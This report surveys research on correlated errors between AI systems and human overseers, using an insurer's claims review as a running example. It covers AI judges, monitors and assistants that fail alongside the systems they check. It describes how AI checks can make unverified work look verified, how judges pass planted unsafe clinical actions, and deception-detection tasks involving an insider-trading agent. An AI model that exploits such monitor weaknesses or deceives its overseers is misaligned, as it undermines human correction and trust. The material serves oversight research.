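Human experts' judgments are often highly correlated too. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 between experts' judgments in sports, economics and medicine. These are correlations between opinions, not errors, so some of the agreement comes from experts being right. In their model, experts agree more when the clues they use are correlated with each other and when they weigh the clues similarly, and less when their judgment is noisy.

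Low correlation isn't valuable in itself, because noise can also produce it. A handler who tossed a coin would have errors uncorrelated with the AI's but would add nothing. A useful second judge needs to know something about the case and to make its errors on different cases from the first. Broomell and Budescu summarise a 1978 analysis in which Hogarth found that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation is better than simply adding the most accurate individuals.

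### Evidence as a pool of cues

Correlation measures how much two judges' errors coincide but not what evidence they share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the evidence itself, as a large pool of equally informative cues about an unknown quantity. The human has seen some cues and the AI others, and each reports the average of what it has seen. In a water-damage claim, the quantity might be the repair cost, and the cues might include the plumber's report, the photographs, local building prices and a phone call with the householder.

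The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. The model measures accuracy by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so a judge who has seen twice as many cues has twice the precision. If the human's precision is τ_H and the AI's is τ_A, the precision that the AI adds is:

added precision = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

Suppose the handler and the AI have each seen 100 cues, 50 of them the same, and each has a precision of 1. Then λ = 0.5 and the AI adds 0.25/0.75, or one third of a unit of precision. This matches Clemen and Winkler's formula, in which two opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent ones.

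Half of the AI's cues are new to the handler, but it adds less than half a unit because it reports a single figure that mixes the new cues with the old ones. If it passed on its 50 new cues separately, the handler would gain the full half unit. This is a reason to prefer assistants that fetch evidence over those that recommend verdicts, as long as the handler has time to read what they fetch.

The model also separates the value of the information from how well the human uses it:

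benefit of AI assistance = value of the new information − cost of misusing it

The effect of an AI's report on a human's decision can be split into two parts. The first is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get from the report. The second is the average gap between that reasoner's decision and the human's. If the second is larger, the human would do better without the AI. This split holds for squared error and a family of similar loss measures, no matter why the human misuses the report.

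### Correlation neglect

Amin and colleagues focus on one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which people treat two opinions as independent even though both rest on shared evidence. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found this bias in experiments.

Treating two judgments as independent when they rest on the same evidence can lead to a very large error. In an example from the paper, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag puts the chance of disease at 6.5%. If the two judges rely on separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI only re-read the test result that worried the physician, the chance would still be 6.5%.

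With partial overlap, correlation neglect reduces the benefit of the AI and may reverse it. Suppose the handler's estimate, the AI's estimate and the handler's background knowledge before opening the file each have a precision of 1. Alone, the handler has an expected squared error of 0.50. With an overlap of 0.5, a perfect reasoner could use the AI's estimate to reduce this to 0.43, while a handler with correlation neglect would reduce it to 0.44. The neglect adds 0.016 to the error, less than the 0.071 reduction available from the AI's estimate, so assistance still helps. But the handler believes the expected error is 0.33.

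If the overlap rises to 0.8, the information lowers the handler's expected error by 0.026, but the misuse raises it by 0.037. The expected error is then 0.51, slightly higher than with no AI.

The best arrangement depends on both the overlap and the AI's precision. The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas, with the handler's precision and background knowledge both set to 1.

| Overlap | Handler alone is best | Assisted handler is best | AI alone is best |
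|---|---|---|---|
| Low (25%) | Never | AI precision below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| Middle (67%) | AI precision below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
| High (80%) | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below 50%, most of the AI's evidence is new to the handler, so even a weak AI helps. Between 50% and 75%, a weak AI mostly repeats what the handler already knows. The handler counts that evidence twice, so the insurer does better to withhold the AI until it improves. Above 75%, the assisted handler is never the best choice, and the insurer should use either the AI alone or the unassisted handler, whichever is more accurate.

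In all three patterns, a sufficiently good AI does better alone. Amin and colleagues therefore describe automation as inevitable, but the result depends entirely on the human never learning. A perfect reasoner in the same model always gains from the AI's estimate and adds to it, so the AI alone is never best. Training, or a screen that separates new evidence from familiar evidence, would raise the threshold for automation.

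The paper does not estimate overlap in any real workplace. It also assumes that people know exactly how accurate the AI is and that their only mistake is double-counting. A handler who ignores the AI out of distrust would lose the benefit of its information for a different reason.

### What the human adds to the AI

An insurer that already has the AI and is deciding whether to keep paying the handler needs to swap their roles in the formula. The overlap is then the share of the handler's cues that the AI already has. This share can be large even when λ is small, because a strong AI has many more cues than the handler.

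Suppose the handler's precision is 1 and λ stays at 20% as the AI improves. When the AI's precision is 1, it has 20% of the handler's cues, and the handler adds 0.67 units of precision. At a precision of 2, the AI has 40% of the cues and the handler adds 0.39. At 4, it has 80% and the handler adds only 0.05. The AI then adds about 3 units to what the handler knows, so it still gives the handler a lot of new information even though the handler is nearly redundant to the insurer.

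Amin and colleagues argue that λ should stay roughly stable as AI improves, because a better AI draws more cues from the same accessible pool, some of which the human has and some not. Their argument rests on an assumption about random sampling rather than on measurement. If so, the lasting human contribution comes from cues outside the pool, such as what the householder says on the phone or how the ceiling looks in person. If the insurer gives the AI the call recordings, the handler contributes less.

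Assistance can also increase the overlap by changing what the handler reads. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may shift when people redirect their attention, but they hold it fixed in their analysis. Suppose the handler has time for 100 cues and the first-stage AI has used 100. Without help, the AI has also used 50 of the handler's cues, and the handler adds one third of a unit. An assistant that highlights the passages behind the AI's decision might raise that number to 80. The handler still reads 100 cues, and the handler's judgment alone would be just as accurate, but it adds only one ninth of a unit.

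But if highlighting sped up reading enough for the handler to get through 150 cues, 80 of them shared and 70 not, the handler would add 0.57 units, more than without help. The handler becomes more valuable if the saved time goes to phoning the plumber, and less valuable if it goes to closing more files. The calculation leaves out any gradual loss of the handler's skill.

### When AI checks make work look verified

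If human contributions shrink while human time stays expensive, the cheapest step is to let the assistant do the verification. Catalini and colleagues put this into their economic model by making the cost of checking a task the lower of two costs:

checking cost = min{human cost, machine cost}

The cost of human verification is the expert's wage times the delay before results become known, divided by the expert's stock of experience. The cost of machine verification is a constant divided by computing power, so it keeps falling as computing power grows. Once it drops below what the firm is willing to spend on verification, many tasks that were too expensive to check count as verifiable without any human checking them.

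In the model's second equation, AI systems drift away from what people intended when their capabilities outpace verification, at a rate set by a parameter η. If the checker and the system it checks fail in the same ways, the effective rate is η × κ, where κ is a correlation multiplier well above 1. So the measured share of verified work can hold steady or rise while the work itself gets worse.

The paper measures harm as the amount of AI activity, times the unverified share, times the degree of misalignment. In an invented example, an AI does 1,000 tasks, people verify 40% of them, and its misalignment is 10%, so the harm equals 60 bad tasks. AI checkers then raise the recorded verified share to 90%, and the firm calculates a harm of only 10 bad tasks. If the checks are worthless and misalignment has meanwhile grown to 20%, the actual harm is 120.

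Catalini and colleagues assume this multiplier, κ, without giving it a value or connecting it to any measured error correlation. They call the equations a reduced form, meaning a shortcut that represents an effect without deriving it, and leave the full treatment to a later version. *Verification Mirage* (2026) supports the premise that a checker can share its maker's failures. It found that all six AI models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. But that doesn't show how much faster a system drifts when the checker shares its maker's failures.

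In some cases, the formula for two judges gives a more favorable result. An AI checker with a 20% error rate and a correlation of 0.4 still finds a tenth of the first-stage AI's errors. If nobody would otherwise have checked the work, that is a small improvement, provided someone can sort the checker's good objections from its bad ones. The checker does harm when it replaces a better human check, or when the firm is reassured by it and hands over more work. Setting κ well above 1 in the model amounts to assuming that such effects outweigh the benefit of the errors the checker catches. The same paper recommends using AI to extend human verification, so its warning is mainly about AI checks that replace human ones.

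### Choosing an assistant that fails elsewhere

The usual answer to shared error is for the insurer to choose an assistant that differs from the first-stage AI, such as a model from another developer. This may help somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), AI judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, two opinions would be worth about 1.3 independent ones if the models came from the same family and about 1.5 if they came from different families.

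A more ambitious approach is to choose or train the assistant for the cases that people get wrong. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what humans miss, which lowers the overlap between its errors and theirs without making the AI less accurate. Strigini and colleagues point out that software that is especially good at finding the cancers readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it is much worse at finding most others.

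Suppose the first-stage AI has wrongly refused 50 claims. Thirty of these mistakes are obvious, and the handler misses 10% of them. The other 20 are subtle, and the handler misses 60% of them. Assistant A flags 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones. Assistant B flags 40% of the obvious mistakes and 60% of the subtle ones. The handler accepts every correct flag, and the example leaves out false alarms.

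| Arrangement | Errors flagged | Missed if the handler checks the rest as before | Missed if the handler approves the rest unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 15 | 50 |
| Assistant A | 31 | 10 | 19 |
| Assistant B | 24 | 7 | 26 |

A would score much higher than B on a standard accuracy test. But B is better for a handler who keeps checking, because it catches errors the handler tends to miss. If the handler relies on the flags instead, A is better, though with either one the handler lets through more errors than they would working alone.

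Building an assistant like B is difficult because the insurer has to know which errors its handlers miss. The insurer usually learns that a handler approved a wrong refusal only if the householder appeals, so it is least likely to have the most useful training examples. Unlike B, an assistant trained to copy the handlers' past decisions would miss the same errors they do.

An assistant like B also leaves the handler more unflagged errors to find, so the handler's own effort matters more. Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers work the same way with a tool as without one, so they propose estimating readers' miss rates separately for cases where the tool succeeds and cases where it fails. The handler in the example misses 25% of the errors that B fails to flag. If that rate rose above 58%, the insurer would catch more errors with no assistant.

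## Measurements of how often AI systems make the same mistakes

The formula for two judges depends on how often two AI systems are wrong on the same cases. Researchers estimate this by giving many AI systems the same test questions and comparing their mistakes. These tests can show that an assistant is likely to repeat the first-stage AI's mistake, but not that a handler would accept it, because no human reviewer takes part.

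### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The answers came from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, the average across pairs of models was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

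More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between the two models.

This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question in the first place. That is the part that matters most to the insurer, because a claim has only two outcomes, so two systems that both get it wrong always make the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that covers both:

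similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

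Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone did not seem to explain the trend.

### Newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. Asked to pick the better of two answers, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, close to the figure Shi and colleagues found for Gemini and Sonnet, and two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. These figures imply that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% of the time overall.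 The three together are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open model, whose weights anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07.

The small model is wrong about a third of the time, so its low correlation of 0.07 does not by itself make it a much better assistant. The table uses the study's average accuracies and correlations to estimate how each kind of second model would handle 1,000 decisions by a leading model that gets 110 of them wrong.

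| Second model | Error correlation | Wrong decisions it disputes | Correct decisions it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, another developer | 0.42 | 57 | 57 |
| Small open model | 0.07 | 62 | 292 |

The small model finds five more errors but raises about five times as many false alarms. A handler would have to check every alarm and might well stop taking them seriously.

Adding more models helps less than pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all of the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The count is small, but it suggests that nearly every model fails on the same few problems, a pattern that pairwise correlations can't show. Majority voting can also reject a right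 answer that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### Faulty answer keys and tempting options

Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so their "errors" coincide. This distorts the results of accurate models most, because they have few real errors. Suppose two models are each truly wrong on 3% of two-option questions, independently of each other, and 5% of the official answers are wrong. Each model would appear wrong on just under 8% of questions, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.59, very close to what Hossain and colleagues measured.

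Faulty official answers could make models appear to share more mistakes than they do. In a check for this, reversing up to 10% of the official answers at random raised the correlation between models' errors only from 0.21 to 0.23. But the check used small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few faulty answers hardly affect the result. An adjustment for question difficulty, based on how often the small models failed each question, is more reassuring. It left the leading models' average correlation at 0.47. Small models would also be marked wrong more often where the official answer was faulty, so the adjustment should have removed at least part of any effect from faulty answers.

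*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) has more direct evidence, though not for leading models. Fifteen models made rough numerical estimates, with no options to choose from, and different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the official answers, but excluding those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

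Models may also make the same mistakes because test writers include tempting wrong options, which attract any model that doesn't know the answer. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong options may be closer to the truth than others. On the Colombian law questions, the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that option was often a tempting one.

Chen tested this by asking the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without options, but almost none with them. Options therefore seem to hide shared failures, probably because some models guess correctly. However, a panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, so errors shared by the judges could have affected the count. Chen also didn't check whether the wrong answers matched, so Kim and colleagues' figures could still overstate how alike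 the models are.

Forecasting avoids both problems, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The insurer routinely handles claims in which a wrong answer looks right. When a policy excludes slow leaks, any mention of damp in a file makes refusal look correct. It doesn't matter much to the insurer whether two systems wrongly refuse a claim because they are similar or because the file is misleading.

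### Six AI judges and planted clinical errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested AI judges on work closer to claims review. AI agents carried out tasks in a simulated hospital record system, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a supplement if it was low. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, some of them scripted, and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. Six open models judged whether each run was correct and safe. A judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

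The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six combined scored about 0.85. Ghafouri's explanation is that combining them added little because their errors largely overlap. The judges flagged 84% of the planted errors on average. If their misses had been independent, a majority (at least four of the six) would have flagged about 94% of them, but the actual majority flagged 87%.

| Planted error | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
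|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Swapped units | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All eight types | 84% | 87% | 71% |

For misreported values, the vote did worse than the average judge, because most judges wrongly passed the same cases. In nine of 40 of these "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri read, the judge wrote that the value contradicted the patient's record but still passed the run.

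The last column shows results for a conventional program that applied fixed rules to the full record. It missed different errors than the majority vote did, and together they caught 97% of the planted errors. That figure probably overstates how well the program works. Ghafouri used only correct runs that had already passed the program's rules, so it could not raise false alarms on them, and real errors may not fit the eight planted types.

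The information shown to the judges mattered more than the number of judges. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged. Showing them the agent's actions raised the score, and adding the data returned by the record system raised it by another 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the score overall and made misreported values harder to catch.

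### AI judges and their own answers

If the assistant is the same model as the first-stage AI, it may also rate that model's output too highly. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and rank all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked those same answers, and the gap ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 places. Comparing rankings of the same answer cancels out differences in quality. Showing the names reduced the gap slightly, so the cause is more likely to be familiar style or content than the label. The physicians' review was unfinished, so it isn't clear which rankings were more accurate.

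Some apparent self-preference may occur because a model that gets a question wrong can also fail to recognise wrong answers to it, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Against that baseline, only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference were still statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better, but that harmful self-preference persists on questions the judge handles badly.

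If the problem is favouritism, the insurer can fix much of it by buying a different model. But if the problem is inability, a different model helps only if it can handle the claims that the first one can't.

A model may favour answers that resemble its own even when it is judging a different model. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. After allowing for accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

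### AI-written peer reviews

Scientific peer review shows the same problem in practice, where conferences ask several reviewers to read each paper, hoping they will notice different things. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. Those reviews resembled one another slightly more than the rest did (0.486 against 0.467 on a text-similarity scale). The difference was much larger when the researchers had AI agents review 60 of the papers from scratch. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

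Two reviews may have similar text just because they share stock phrases. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) instead used an AI model to list the problems each review raised, then calculated, for each pair of reviews, the share of problems on the shorter list that appeared in both. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.5 new problems to those in the first two, down from 6.1, even though reviews didn't get shorter.

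Two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written than when it flagged neither. Having an AI rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point, so style explains only part of the gap. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers used AI in ways the detector missed. Gusev's comparison can't show that AI caused the change, because reviewers who use AI may differ in other ways and the detector also flags many human reviews that an AI has only polished.

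### What a buyer can change

The insurer can't control the text that developers train their models on, and that text may be an important source of shared error. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained tiny models on data in which half the answers were false. When all the false answers followed one consistent rule, the models preferred the true answer to a false one only 47% of the time. When the false answers followed ten different rules, the figure was 90%. If the same holds for large models, a misconception that many documents repeat in the same form could end up in models from every developer. But the rules in this experiment were artificial, and none of the studies of large models isolates the effect of training data.

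The insurer can choose models from different developers or with different architectures, but the benefit seems modest. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8, on top of an average of 42%. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Goel and colleagues found that using a quite different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap between related and unrelated models, so the benefit may depend on the task.

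Missing evidence is the easiest cause to fix. If the first-stage AI and the assistant both read a summary of the claim that leaves out page 41, using a different model won't reveal the burst pipe. The insurer can give the assistant the original file and add fixed rules for anything a program can check, such as whether anyone opened the plumber's report before refusing the claim.

An insurer can also test candidates without estimating any correlation, by mixing past decisions it knows were wrong with correct ones and counting how many of each a candidate disputes. This applies Ghafouri's method to real files. But the test will leave out errors that nobody caught, as does training an assistant on past errors.

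## Experiments in which people oversee AI with AI help

An assistant that repeats the first-stage AI's mistake does harm only if the handler accepts the mistake. Several experiments have used cases with known answers to measure how often people accept an AI's mistakes. The most useful ones report people's accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, because only their accuracy on the cases it got wrong resembles a catch rate.

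### Early work on AI critics

In an early test, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid contractors hid bugs in the code and then rated critiques of it, partly on whether the critiques mentioned those bugs. These seeded errors were meant to train the critic, not to keep a reviewer alert.

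CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers then gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a pre-filled draft. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote unaided, but no more complete than CriticGPT's.

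The contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms. CriticGPT reported non-existent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its drafts lowered that rate, but it stayed above the rate for people working alone, so the drafts caused some mistakes that the contractors would otherwise have avoided.

CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. This comparison looks more favourable to CriticGPT than it is, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. In about three out of four flagged answers, the reviewer did not find a serious problem.

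These results don't show whether contractors got worse at finding the bugs that CriticGPT missed. Later experiments measure that kind of loss and go beyond short pieces of code to factual claims, deception and the actions of AI agents.

### People with and without an assistant

The largest of these experiments, by Shi and colleagues, used 3,957 questions from eight datasets. They chose tasks that people and models both often get wrong. In some, people judged whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Other questions covered cultural knowledge, logic puzzles, facts to look up on the web, or which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. 416 online raters made 35,613 judgments, three for each question in each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the committee's.

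In the first condition, raters had no help. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The candidates appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from deferring to the model. In the third, raters used the split-task method, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

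Committees were right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with split tasks, so assistance made little difference overall. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, committee accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with its candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with split tasks. On questions that the models got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with candidate answers and 11.5 points higher with split tasks.

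The table converts these percentages into counts. It treats the model's own answer as the first-stage AI's decision and the committee's answer as the verdict.

| Per 1,000 questions | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers overturned | Committee right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 127 | 155 | 625 |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 71 | 107 | 617 |
| Gemini, no help | 132 | 142 | 625 |
| Gemini, split tasks | 80 | 69 | 645 |

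With candidate answers, committees corrected 56 fewer errors but made 48 fewer false overrides, so the average barely changed. With split tasks, they corrected 52 fewer errors but made 73 fewer false overrides, so the average improved modestly. In both cases, committees agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

On the robot questions, committees without help gave the right verdict on 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for committees given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given split tasks. Accuracy on safe plans went up with help, so assisted raters were more willing to let the robot go ahead, whether the plan was safe or unsafe.

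### How assisted raters lost the right answer

When Sonnet's list for a deception question included the right answer but ranked a wrong one first, raters choosing from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. On the questions about chatbot replies, the figure was 16%. The raters couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't following it. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, since it wrote the case for every candidate.

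In one deception question, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had based the decision partly on those tips. The dataset labels the message as not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's list gave reasons for both verdicts, and all three assisted raters called the message deceptive. They were less confident on average than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the suggestion despite doubts.

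Splitting a task into smaller judgments could steer people in a less obvious way. For one pair of chatbot replies, assisted raters had to judge which reply responded better to the user's concern and which was better overall, but Gemini had already filled in the same reply for both questions. All three assisted raters chose that reply, while all three unaided raters chose the other one, which the user had preferred.

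Assistance could also lead raters to make errors that the AI didn't make. One question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini found the right name, but the three raters saw only its pre-filled parts. Each rater started from a different pre-filled fact and reached a different wrong director.

### Choosing between the person and the model

Shi and colleagues also found that people make useful second judges. Human errors correlated less with model errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60), so unaided committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the committee would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

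A routing rule automatically chooses whether a person or the model answers each question, usually by sending the question to the person when the model's confidence is low. The researchers tested rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. They picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, which should overstate how well the method works. Even so, the rules averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the person or the model did better alone.

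The main problem is that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. When a question Sonnet got right and one it got wrong were each picked at random, its stated confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini was 68%, and chance would give 50%. Models were also often highly confident in wrong answers. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 questions that unaided committees got right, so the confidence rule kept Sonnet's answer. One rule for Gemini never chose the human's answer.

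Routing did not undo the losses from assistance either. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, combining Sonnet with assisted raters gave accuracy 7.2 percentage points lower than combining it with unaided raters. In a claims office, the handler might never see a wrong refusal made with high confidence, and the assistant might persuade the handler to accept one made with low confidence.

### Limits of the comparison

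Shi and colleagues recruited raters for each condition separately in July and August 2026, and the records don't show whether raters were assigned at random. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore come from differences between the raters. Eleven unaided raters together gave three answers to each of the 640 robot questions, an average of about 175 answers each, while 43 people gave the same total number of answers with split tasks. A few unusually careful raters, or more practice, could have raised the unaided score.

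The paper's "model wrong" category also refers to the model's answer when working alone, not to the advice each rater saw. The two could differ a lot because Sonnet could search the web when it answered factual questions alone, but not when it assisted raters. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on the web-fact questions by 26.3 points, which more than accounts for the fall in the overall average. On the remaining questions, they raised accuracy by about one point. So some of the drop came from the assistant's lack of web search, which is easier to fix than an assistant's persuasiveness.

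The researchers paired each form of help with only one model, so the effect of the help cannot be separated from the effect of the model. The results also depended on how the data were handled. On the culture questions, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers given with split tasks. This difference accounted for most of the apparent advantage of split tasks on those questions before the researchers corrected it.

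The loss of corrections still looks fairly reliable, because it appears with both kinds of help and remains when the eight datasets are weighted equally. But this result applies to an insurer that uses the same model as first-stage AI and assistant. Using an assistant from another developer might reduce the loss, although Sonnet and Gemini share so many errors that the improvement could be small.

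### Evidence, candidate answers and verdicts

Jain and colleagues better test the effect of the form of assistance, because they kept the task and the assistant the same and varied what raters saw on the screen. Separate groups of raters checked AI-written sentences under ten conditions. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker alone was right on 60.5% of these, while unaided human committees were right on 71.3%.

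Search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI judged correctly. On sentences the AI misjudged, accuracy was 61.5% without the evidence and 64.0% with it, not a significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but where the AI was wrong, this help made raters significantly less accurate than those with no help. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the fullest form of help produced no significant overall gain.

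Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference, and neither did a "debate" format with opposing AI arguments. The quotations seem to have been what helped. They can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, a handler who sees the plumber's report can notice the overnight burst even if the assistant would have upheld the refusal.

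Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested similar forms of help to Shi and colleagues, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the assistant. They also gave help only on questions where the model had low confidence. On 122 of these questions, showing people two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

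Two candidate answers therefore did not measurably reduce corrections here, while three candidates were associated with a large reduction in the later study. The results may not conflict. GPT-5-mini was wrong on only about 76 of the 122 questions, which is too few for a precise estimate. Unaided people also got so few of these questions right that the suggestions could not have lowered that number much. The participants still showed signs of deference, favouring the first suggestion even when the second was right.

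Xu and colleagues also had the model divide questions into parts and pass the uncertain ones to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on web facts. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and made no difference to deception detection. In one deception task, the model split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

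The gain on long texts is hard to credit to human judgment, because the model passed only 0.5% of the parts to people and then wrote the final answer itself. Accuracy can rise whether people contribute well or contribute very little, so it helps to record who answered which part.

### Checking what an agent did

AI agents that browse websites or write code often leave a trace, a record of their steps. A reviewer has to work out from the trace whether the result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this task, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

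In the first, participants asked a browsing agent to do tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second experiment compared ways of summarising a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted wrong results often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

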